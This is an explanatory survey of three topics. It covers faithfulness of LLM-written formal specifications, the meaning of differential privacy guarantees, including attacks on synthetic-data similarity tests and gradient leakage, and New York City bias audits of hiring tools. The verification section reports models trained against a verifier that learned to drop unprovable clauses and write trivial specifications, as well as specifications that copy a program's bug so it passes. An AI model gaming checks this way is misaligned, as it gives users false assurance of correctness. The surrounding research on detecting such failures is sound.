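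### Why copying the code makes the proof easy

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied specifications that a language model writes for existing programs. They used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Contest problems suit this study because each comes with a requirement in ordinary language that is more precise than most industrial ones.

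In one contest problem, the program must return the number of cells in a diamond called the rhombus of order n. The rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each later rhombus adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. One correct solution is a single line that returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5 and 13 for the first three orders.

Given only this code, the model GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1". The verifier proved it at once, because the postcondition repeats the program. The precondition also seems to come from the code, since it allows n up to 32,768, the largest value for which the formula's result fits in a 32-bit integer.

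When the model also saw the requirement, it followed the contest's own definition. It defined the count c by

c(1) = 1 and c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1),

and required the program to return c(n). Proving that the program does so takes an induction whose main step is one line of algebra:

2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1.

The verifier's solvers do not perform induction automatically, so verification failed, although the program is correct and this specification is closer to the requirement.

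If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, the program would report five cells for a rhombus that has one. A specification copied from that code would be 2n(n + 1) + 1, and the verifier would prove that the program meets it just as quickly. The verifier therefore certifies the program against a copied specification whether or not the program is right. The faithful specification requires the program to return c(n). No verifier could prove this of the faulty program, and this verifier cannot prove it of the correct one either.

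### Results on correct and incorrect programs

Wang and colleagues first gave the 500 correct programs to three language models, with different amounts of information. A function's signature is its name and the types of its inputs and output.

| What the model saw | Specifications verified, all three models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 341 of 1,500 (22.7%) | 183 of 500 (36.6%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) | 126 of 500 (25.2%) |
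| Requirement and signature | 139 of 1,500 (9.3%) | 52 of 500 (10.4%) |

Hiding the requirement raised the success rate, but GPT-5.5 accounts for 57 of the 64 extra successes. The other two models did about equally well with and without the requirement. Anyone who judged these methods by how often the verifier accepts the result would conclude that the requirement is at best useless.

The researchers then gave the models the requirement together with each of the 903 wrong programs, without mentioning that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should fail verification, because the program does not meet the requirement. To find out why each specification passed or failed, they ran it on up to 40 test cases and recorded which of the program's right and wrong answers it allowed.

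| Outcome for wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program rejected, specification faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 | 676 |
| Program rejected, specification also wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 | 368 |
| Program accepted, specification copied the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 | 111 |
| Program accepted, specification too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 | 74 |
| Program rejected, specification unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 | 501 |
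| Specification not valid | 413 | 176 | 390 | 979 |
| Attempts | 903 | 903 | 903 | 2,709 |

About a quarter of the attempts produced a faithful specification. This figure is probably too low for GPT-5.5, which wrote complex specifications that the automatic procedure often could not classify. In a sample of 50 of its specifications, people classified 15 as faithful, while the procedure classified only 7 as faithful.

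Of the 185 specifications that wrongly passed, 111 had copied the bug and 74 were only weak. The classification is imperfect, but people who examined 150 specifications by hand also found more that followed the faulty code (48) than weak ones (27). The models copied these bugs even though they had been given the requirement. Wang and colleagues did not test specifications written from faulty code alone, where a model would have little besides the bug to describe.

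A successful verification was still some evidence that a program was correct, since 18.5% of attempts on correct programs passed, compared with 6.8% on wrong ones. If half of all programs were correct, about 73% of successful verifications would be of correct programs. In this benchmark, where most programs are wrong, the figure was 60%. False acceptances were most common for programs without branches, which are the easiest to verify. Among these, 28% of attempts on wrong programs passed, compared with 60% on correct ones.

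Letting a model revise its specification after seeing the verifier's errors helped somewhat. Together with an earlier step in which the model analyzed the requirement alone, revision raised the success rate from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% on wrong ones, where success means a faithful specification that the program fails. But an error on a wrong program is ambiguous. The model can keep a specification that correctly exposed a bug, or change it until the program passes. On wrong programs, GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer faithful specifications after revision (251) than before (256).

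An informal method, HoarePrompt, was better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. It has a language model reason in ordinary language about what each part of a program does, then judge whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of wrong ones. A proof is more rigorous than a model's judgment, but here the proofs depended on specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote from the requirement and code. Verification against those specifications accepted 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of wrong ones in the full benchmark.

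The programs were short, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these percentages may not hold for larger software or stronger models.

### Training a model to satisfy the verifier

Training can also put pressure on models to pass verification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers gave the models the code but no requirement. At first, they rewarded the models for valid syntax and for passing verification. The pass rate rose, but the specifications got worse as the models learned to leave out clauses they could not prove and to write trivial ones.

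The researchers then added a reward for strength. A new specification earned it by being at least as strong as a reference, which means that

P_ref ⟹ P_new, and, whenever P_ref holds, Q_new ⟹ Q_ref.

The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows, and for those inputs the new postcondition must rule out every output that the reference rules out. Adding this requirement stopped the decline in quality, though the pass rate was slightly lower than without it. On 300 harder programs, the largest model's specifications passed 14.0% of the time after this training, up from 8.3%, and matched or exceeded the reference 7.7% of the time, up from 4.7%.

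The reward discourages weak specifications but not ones that copy the code. Another language model had written the reference specifications for the same code, so a stronger specification was one that described the code more precisely, and the strongest possible specification of a program with a bug describes the bug exactly.

Without such pressure, models did not usually write empty specifications. In one example from Yan and colleagues, most of a model's 128 attempts before reinforcement learning contained meaningful postconditions but left some out. They also tried a fully trained model on six small programs with typical bugs, and it never wrote an empty specification. Dafny rejected three of the six programs because it could not prove the intended condition. Six programs are too few to establish a rate, but partial specifications seem a more realistic concern than empty ones when models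 are not rewarded only for passing.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

Blank specifications can be the norm when a system's prompt doesn't ask for anything else. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and software translates it into Python. They ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem.

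| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| All attempts that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The verifier had no postcondition to prove for about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, though it still proved other properties, such as termination. The programs came with worked examples, but Dafny treats those as assumptions during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The tests show that most of the HumanEval programs were correct. On LiveCodeBench, the verifier accepted 92.2% of the attempts, but only 55.2% passed the tests.

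Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. They do not blame the original system, whose prompt includes an example without a postcondition.

For the 1.9% figure, Vempaty and colleagues counted a postcondition as tied to a separate specification if it mentions a function or condition defined there. They warn that a postcondition without such a tie is not necessarily empty. For example, "the result is twice the input" is meaningful but has no tie. A postcondition can also have a tie and be meaningless, if it refers to a named condition that is always true. The 5.3% figure is therefore a better guide to how many programs had any proved relation between input and output, but it is an upper limit because some of those postconditions may be trivial.

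The researchers' own system requires the tie, and it still produced faulty programs. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another set 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests, but a specification can also be too weak even when it is tied. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a condition named "MaxCorrect", which requires only that the output not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes.

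### Checking a specification against known outputs

An assessor can find such weaknesses by testing the specification itself. Post2Exe, a method from the VeriContest benchmark, turns a postcondition into a small program that checks whether the postcondition allows a proposed output for a given input. The assessor then runs this program on outputs known to be right or wrong.

An assessor needs to test a specification against both wrong and correct outputs, and neither should come from running the program under test. A specification that accepts wrong outputs is too weak. The specification for sorting would allow an empty list for [5, 3, 5, 2], and "MaxCorrect" would allow 0 for [5, 3, 7]. Testing with correct outputs exposes a specification that has copied a bug, such as the faulty formula for the rhombus, which would reject the correct answer of one cell for n = 1.

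Vempaty and colleagues applied this method to the 1,316 Rust programs from the second set that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535, or 40.7%, passed the complete set of checks, which also compares the preconditions. Most of these programs therefore gave the right answers in the tests but had been verified against specifications that did not adequately state what the programs were meant to do.

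Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles*, built a similar check into the writing of specifications, with much more encouraging results. They gave language models 110 Dafny programs, each with a comment describing its purpose and some test cases. Dafny checks a test case using only the specification of the function under test, not its code. To prove that sorting [5, 3, 5, 2] gives [2, 3, 5], it needs a postcondition that rules out every other answer. A weak postcondition therefore makes the test fail, even if the code is correct.

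When Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel with up to eight attempts, 98.2% of the programs passed verification and their tests. The researchers compared the models' preconditions and postconditions with expert-written ones and found them logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs (96.4%). The other four matched the code but not the comment. In one, the comment specified any position at which a value occurs in a list, but the code happened to return the first, and the model's postcondition required that.

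Ordinary tests could not detect this mistake because the postcondition was too strict. Faria and colleagues added statements that should be impossible to prove, such as the claim that a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] must return the first position. Dafny could prove this claim from the specification, which revealed the mistake. Given this kind of feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four specifications.

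The two results, 96.4% and a quarter, are less contradictory than they appear. Faria and colleagues used working programs, so a model that copied the code's behaviour would usually still arrive at the right specification. They also supplied tests that any successful specification had to pass. Their results show that models can write good specifications for short, correct programs when there is an independent check. Wang and colleagues tested the case people want verification for, where nobody knows whether the program is correct.

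### Vacuity checks, from circuits to mathematics

Testing outputs does not help if a theorem's assumptions can never be true. Engineers met this problem in hardware verification, where a specification may require that every request eventually receive an acknowledgement. A circuit in which no request ever occurs satisfies that specification. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM described an automatic way to detect such vacuous passes. Their method replaces part of the specification with something else. If no replacement could change the result, that part played no role, and an engineer should find out why.

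Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, apply the same idea to mathematics that language models have translated into Lean. Once a theorem has a proof, their software replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless dummy and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another and anything follows from a contradiction.

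Mei and Douglas developed the check after finding a theorem of this kind in their own work. It concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, in the quarter of the complex plane where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The reference work lists the zeros in order of increasing distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no smallest one to put first. The theorem therefore applied to nothing, like a program whose precondition no input can meet. Lean accepted the proof, and every other method that Mei and Douglas compared, including language models asked to judge the translation, accepted the statement as faithful.

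The dummy test has a narrow range and raises many false alarms. Together with some simpler tests for trivial proofs, it flagged 39 statements in three outside collections of formalized mathematics. The collections already listed 13 of these as incorrect, expert review found new defects in 5, and the other 21 were false alarms. Only the simpler tests could run on two of the collections, because those lacked the complete proofs that the dummy test needs.

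A vacuity check would also miss most of the faulty specifications described above. The copied formula for the rhombus is not vacuous, because nearly any other program would violate it, and neither is the sorting specification, because it rules out unsorted lists. Detecting these faults requires checking the specifications against known outputs. Mei and Douglas use a comparable test for mathematics that evaluates formulas at sample points. In one case, the original statement in ordinary language was false. It claimed a bound for a whole class of functions, but for the function eᶻ the bound would require |z| ≤ C|z|² for some fixed C, which fails when z is close enough to 0. The Lean version was an accurate translation, so comparing it with the original could not reveal the error.

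### A statement fixed before its proof

Famous mathematical conjectures avoid most of these difficulties because they are published before anyone has a proof to certify. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and Lean's main mathematical library contains a formal statement of it. Anyone who submits a proof has to prove that statement and cannot change it to suit the argument. Lean checks the proof, however long it is, so people only have to read the statement.

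A short statement can still be wrong, as the flawed theorem about the Fresnel integral was, at only a few lines long. A reader of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean also has to trust the library's definition of the zeta function. But that definition is public, and mathematicians can test it against known facts about the function without consulting any proof of the hypothesis.

The definition in the rhombus problem takes two lines, and the contest organisers wrote it before anyone submitted a solution. Few programs have a requirement written down so precisely in advance. The copied formula was easier to prove only because the verifier could not do a simple induction, and language models can write inductive proofs for Lean. In one example from Bursuc and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a program for a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous four, and proved by induction that the program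 matches the sequence's definition. As proofs become easier to produce, ease of proof becomes a weaker reason to take a specification from the code.

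## Privacy guarantees in released data and deployed models

The definition of differential privacy is older than most of the work that people now check against it, but it leaves open the size of ε and the unit of data to protect. Whoever deploys a system chooses both, so a claim of differential privacy can be true and still guarantee very little privacy. Some other privacy claims, such as those for synthetic data and federated learning, are based on a test or the system's design rather than on a definition of privacy.

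### How much a given ε allows

An observer who starts with even odds on whether a person's data went into a model can become at most 73% certain at ε = 1. For any starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds after ≤ e^ε · odds before.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
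| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These figures are upper bounds, and an attacker may learn far less. Randomized response, which survey researchers have used since 1965 to ask sensitive yes-or-no questions, is one method that reaches the bound. The respondent flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to pick a random answer. Each answer then has a three-in-four chance of being true, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

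The same ε gives more protection when there are more possible answers. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) considers a case in which people report one of 3,790 emoji. At an ε of 1.1, more than 99.9% of the reports would be wrong. ε would have to be about 9.3 for three in four reports to be true. A large ε can therefore leave an attacker uncertain when there are thousands of possibilities, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who has already narrowed them down to two.

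### What counts as one unit

A guarantee of ε = 2 per record compares datasets that differ in one record. To find what it promises someone with ten records, imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e², so removing all ten changes it by at most

(e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million.

The guarantee for the whole person is therefore ε = 20, and the upper bound on the confidence of an attacker who starts from even odds rises from 88% to 99.9999998%. A closer analysis of a particular system may give a tighter bound, but the per-record certificate does not guarantee one.

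The ε values also add up when an organisation analyses one person's data repeatedly. Ten analyses, each with ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1.

### Values in use

Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to learn which emoji and new words people type. Each device adds noise to its data before sending it, so users do not have to trust Apple with the original data. This is called local differential privacy. Apple did not announce its settings. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by decompiling the software, changing its configuration files and watching what it sent (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Apple later published values for iOS 11 in its *Differential Privacy Technical Overview*.

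Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite an April 2023 Census Bureau privacy budget for the 2020 US census as an example of ε above 50. Google's figure comes from *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language model with one billion parameters.

| Deployment | ε | Unit | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, macOS 10.12 | 1 or 2 | One contribution, such as an emoji | 73% or 88% |
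| Apple, macOS 10.12, four features together | Up to 16 | One day's allowance of contributions | 99.99999% |
| Apple, iOS 11 | 2 or 4 | One contribution | 88% or 98% |
| 2020 US census | Above 50 | One census record | Practically 100% |
| VaultGemma | At most 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 88% |

The last column leaves out δ, the small extra term in relaxed versions of the definition. For the census, where everyone is supposed to be in the data, the ceiling should be read as a limit on an observer's certainty about which of two possible answers is on someone's form, rather than "certainty about presence". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), written by the Bureau's own researchers, is a guide to such interpretations.

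Apple's figure of 16 is the sum of the daily allowances for four features: two new words at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one emoji and one search item at ε = 1 each. The allowances renewed every day and unused amounts carried over, so the total for one device had no upper limit. In practice, the daily maximum was 6 on macOS, where the links were not yet active, and 14 on iOS 10.1.1.

Defining a privacy guarantee per day suits a system that renews its privacy budget daily, but repeated reports can reveal habits that last longer than a day. In a simplified case, a phone reports one unchanging yes-or-no fact each day with ε = 1, so each report is true 73% of the time. Someone who could link 31 of these reports to the same phone and took the majority answer would be right more than 99% of the time.

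Apple says nobody can link the contributions, because it attaches no identifiers to them and does not store internet addresses. It also keeps the data for at most 18 months. These safeguards are useful, but users have to trust Apple to apply them, and local differential privacy was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

The iOS 11 values are higher. If the published limits apply to each feature separately, someone using all six features with a stated ε could reach a total ε of 38 a day. Apple has since extended differential privacy to its generative AI features, for users who agree to share analytics. In a post quoted by MacStories, Apple says it polls devices to learn whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and that hundreds of people must use a term before it becomes discoverable.

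### VaultGemma's text sequences

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start and released it openly. Sinha and colleagues specify that the guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and that repeated copies of a sequence in the training data count as separate units.

That matters because the training mixture could include one document up to seven times, though for most sources the maximum was below three. If a short document filled one sequence and appeared seven times, the simple calculation would give ε = 14 for the document. A longer document would span several sequences, and the guarantee does not limit how many documents mention the same person. The description of private pretraining in the paper's introduction is broader than this guarantee: learning "without being overly influenced by any single document or user's data".

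The team also tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model did so at a detectable rate. This is good evidence against verbatim copying. It is weaker evidence that the model has not memorized facts that appear in many documents in different words, which the sequence-level guarantee also covers least.

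Even this guarantee made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while a non-private Gemma model of the same size answered 39.8%. The team estimates that VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier. Developers can avoid much of this loss by applying differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model, but the guarantee then covers none of the data from the original training.

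### One model with several values of ε

Researchers usually can't compute the exact ε of a training run, so they prove an upper limit on it. A better proof gives a smaller upper limit for the same model. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this by training simple classifiers with different amounts of noise and analysing each in three ways. They also ran a membership inference attack, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of non-members as members. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would have correctly flagged 5% of members.

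| Noise level | ε, Rényi analysis | ε, advanced composition | ε, simple addition | Members caught | Accuracy relative to a model without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.76 | 0.5 | 4.23 | 51.2 | 5.3% | 7% |
| 6.99 | 1 | 12.3 | 125 | 5.6% | 14% |
| 1.06 | 10 | 37,722 | 8,421 | 7.8% | 71% |

In the middle row, a developer could replace a claim of ε = 125 with one of ε = 1 without changing the model. The lower figure is correct and more informative, but reporting it doesn't make the people in the data any safer.

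Two models with the same ε are not necessarily equally private. Erlingsson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Jayaraman and Evans had trained models to a target of ε = 10 using different analyses of privacy loss. The attack consistently identified 329 members of the training set from the model built with the Rényi analysis and none from the model built with simple addition. The Rényi analysis gives a tighter bound, so its model needed much less noise to meet the same target.

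A successful attack also proves a lower limit on ε. For the model in the last row, the attack showed only that ε was at least 0.04, while the best proof showed that it was at most 10. The true value could be anywhere in between. Because the attack was simple, its poor results do not show that ε is close to 0.04.

### Synthetic data that pass similarity tests

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a model trained on real ones. Companies sell software that generates synthetic data so that organizations such as hospitals and banks can share data without exposing real people. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, looked at twelve such companies. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy law. Five did not offer differential privacy and relied on tests of how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones.

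The provider splits the real data in half, trains the model on one half and holds back the other. Synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training records than the held-back records are. One test compares the share of exact copies. Another compares the 5th percentile of distances to the nearest training record. A third divides the distance to the nearest record by the distance to the second-nearest, to give unusual people extra protection. Data that pass all three tests count as "truly anonymous".

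A copy of the held-back half passes every test, because that half is the benchmark for how close a dataset may be to the training records. Releasing it would publish half of the real records. A dataset that contains every unusual training record, very slightly altered, also passes if the provider adds enough copies of one harmless record to push the altered records below the 5th percentile.

Ganev and De Cristofaro attacked five kinds of generative model. Their attacker can request synthetic data, add records to the data, and see the privacy test scores whenever the data pass. Several companies offer customers these scores as proof of privacy. To find out whether a known person was in the training data, the attacker runs the tests twice, once with that person's record added. If the share of exact copies changes, the person was in the training data. In a trial on one unusual record, the attack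 was always right and took two queries and less than a second.

Recovering unknown records takes more work. The attacker looks for small, isolated clusters in the synthetic data, which are likely to correspond to unusual people. The tests report only summary scores, but the attacker can calculate one candidate record's distance to the training data by submitting it with 100 copies of a common record. A distance of zero means the attacker has found a real record. If the candidate is close but not exact, the attacker changes one column at a time until the distance falls to zero.

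| Dataset | Unusual records recovered from generated samples | After also changing columns |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, reduced version | 96–100% | Not needed |
| Adult | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Census | 15–84% | 82–99% |
| MNIST | 0% | 80–99% |

The ranges cover the five kinds of model, and the percentages apply to unusual records, not to all the training data. The attack depends on repeated access to the test scores, so someone who has downloaded a single synthetic dataset could not carry it out. Training the generative model with differential privacy did not stop the attack, because the scores still came from the real data without any noise. The dataset that copies the held-back records exposes them without any attack, and is enough to refute the claim that passing the tests makes data anonymous.

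### The 2025 expert consensus

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked thirteen specialists to rate recommendations anonymously over three rounds, with feedback after each. The panel agreed on ten of eleven, including that similarity measures should not be used on their own to report privacy. Closeness to a real record matters only if the record could identify someone, so a similarity test can flag harmless data as a privacy risk.

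The panel preferred to measure what an attacker could infer. For membership in the data, that means comparing an attack with guessing, because raw scores can mislead. A common score, F1, combines the share of the attacker's membership claims that are right with the share of members the attacker finds. An attacker who claims that everyone is a member gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the population is in the data, but only 0.02 if 1% is. The panel was uncertain about only one recommendation, a proposed threshold of 0.2 for the improvement over guessing.

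For sensitive attributes such as a diagnosis, the panel recommended comparing how well an attacker can predict them for people in the data and people outside it. A difference counts as unacceptable only if the predictions for people in the data are also accurate in absolute terms. The comparison keeps ordinary scientific findings, which help predict things about everyone, from counting as privacy violations. The panel also wanted measurements for all records, not just a group chosen in advance as vulnerable, so it would not accept the recovery rates for unusual records as a general measure.

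The panel agreed that ε does not adequately measure disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that differentially private synthetic data need the same tests as any other synthetic data. The coordinators recruited the panel largely from one journal's editorial board and one conference's committees, and Domingo-Ferrer, a prominent critic of large ε, co-wrote the paper. The panel's conclusions are informed opinion from one part of the field, which is weaker evidence than the counterexamples against similarity tests.

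### Data that never leave the device

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server, so a developer can truthfully say that the data never leave the device. The update may still reveal information about the data to the server, though a user might take the developer's claim to mean that it reveals nothing.

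A small calculation shows how much that can be. Suppose the first layer of a network computes z = Wx + b from an input x, and the device calculates its update from a single example. Let L be the error that training tries to reduce and g its rate of change with respect to z. The update then contains

∂L/∂b = g and ∂L/∂W = g·xᵀ.

The server can recover the input x exactly by dividing the update's entry for a weight by its entry for the corresponding bias. If those entries are 0.6 and 0.2, the input was 3. Updates computed from many examples mix the inputs together and make recovery harder. But in 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han reported in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that they could recover images and text from the updates of deeper networks by adjusting a made-up input until it produced the same update.

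Adding noise to the updates can provide differential privacy, but the resulting ε depends on whom the guarantee protects against. Cyffers explains that if each of n devices adds enough Gaussian noise for a local guarantee of ε, the combined update has a central guarantee of roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 devices, the same noise can therefore give a central ε of about 1 against people who see only the combined model and a local ε of 100 against a server that sees each device's update.

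### The dispute over large ε

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that differential privacy's guarantee is meaningless when ε is large. People adopt a formal privacy model to avoid measuring disclosure risk afterwards, but at large ε any remaining protection comes from the particular noise added and has to be measured. They object that many organisations still describe such data as protected by differential privacy and do no further tests. They concede that k-anonymity, the alternative they prefer, can also leave people unprotected when two overlapping releases are combined.

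Cyffers replies that the definition is working as it should, because a large ε after careful accounting correctly shows that nobody has yet achieved privacy for the task. Better methods may lower ε for some tasks, though this has not yet happened for image recognition on ImageNet, where a fully private model with ε = 8 reached 39.2% accuracy, against about 90% for the best non-private models. Other tasks may never be private. For example, an accurate model of which advertisements a person will click has to reveal the preference that the guarantee is meant to hide.

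Cyffers is more worried about developers who get a smaller ε by narrowing what the guarantee covers. A guarantee can protect only the label, such as whether someone clicked, and treat everything else about the person as public. It can also ignore pretraining on public data that overlap with the private data. A system with a larger ε that covers all the data and every stage of training may therefore be safer. Cyffers also fears that complaints about ε push organisations towards methods such as similarity tests, which provide no comparable number and which researchers then have to break one by one.

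The two positions differ less on certificates than they seem to. Cyffers accepts that developers may use an algorithm with a large ε only "without claiming full privacy guarantees", and criticises Apple's first deployment for advertising a small budget that grew every day. Neither side would defend certifying a system as "private" because it has ε = 50. The reply works only for readers who see and understand ε, the unit and the trust assumptions. A large ε is not an honest report to someone who sees only the words "differentially private".

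### NIST's guidelines

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 800-226, guidelines meant to help organisations judge privacy claims. NIST gives the example of a software vendor that promises its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, December 2023 draft) treats ε ≤ 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais warn that values near the top of that range do not always provide meaningful privacy, though this depends heavily on the situation. They also warn against comparing guarantees that have different units, even when ε is the same.

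Their framework, kept in the final version, is a pyramid in which each layer relies on those below it. The top layer contains ε and the unit of privacy. The middle includes whether the algorithm is correct and whether the software leaks. The base includes who can see the raw data and whom users have to trust. If someone steals the raw data, the guarantee is worthless, whatever the value of ε.

Near and Darais see the guidelines as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe settings for each of these hazards and allow certification. Non-experts could then rely on a certificate without understanding ε. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *We Need a Standard* that organisations often do not fully disclose the guarantees of their deployed systems. For now, even an expert may therefore be unable to tell how strong a claimed differential privacy guarantee is.

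## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City law

Since July 2023, New York City employers have had to publish measurements of bias for some of their hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

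The New York City Council (2021) defined a bias audit broadly, as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then set out the minimum calculations, which all lead to one statistic, the impact ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find and reported that nearly all gave figures only for the categories the law requires.

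### Who needs an audit

The law covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions, but it would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight.

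Tools that search résumé banks or invite people to apply are exempt, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position. Employers are responsible for the audit, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) notes that a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

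### Impact ratios and the four-fifths guideline

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate "divided by the selection rate of the most selected category". If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, so the audit would expose a classifier that rejected every Black woman while selecting each sex and each race at equal rates overall.

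The 0.80 figure comes from the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.80, and it would be 0.78 if one fewer woman were selected.

The guideline is only a rough way to screen for disparate impact. Under the law, a hiring practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it looks neutral. The employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A ratio below 0.80 is therefore a reason to investigate, but a ratio on either side of 0.80 does not establish whether the employer complied with the law. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the guideline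 "merely a rule of thumb".

The ratio ignores sample size. With 50 men and 50 women, selection rates of 30% and 24% mean that the tool selected 15 men and 12 women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time if the tool treated both groups alike. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, it would arise less than 1% of the time. The ratio can also be high despite a large difference in rejection rates when a tool selects nearly everyone. If it selects 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91, but members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

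### What the rule leaves open

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a hiring tool must meet. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the law does not require employers to act on audit results, even those that suggest a disparate impact, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The rule's example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

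The audit also doesn't have to test whether "culture fit" predicts job performance. A tool that selected candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample.

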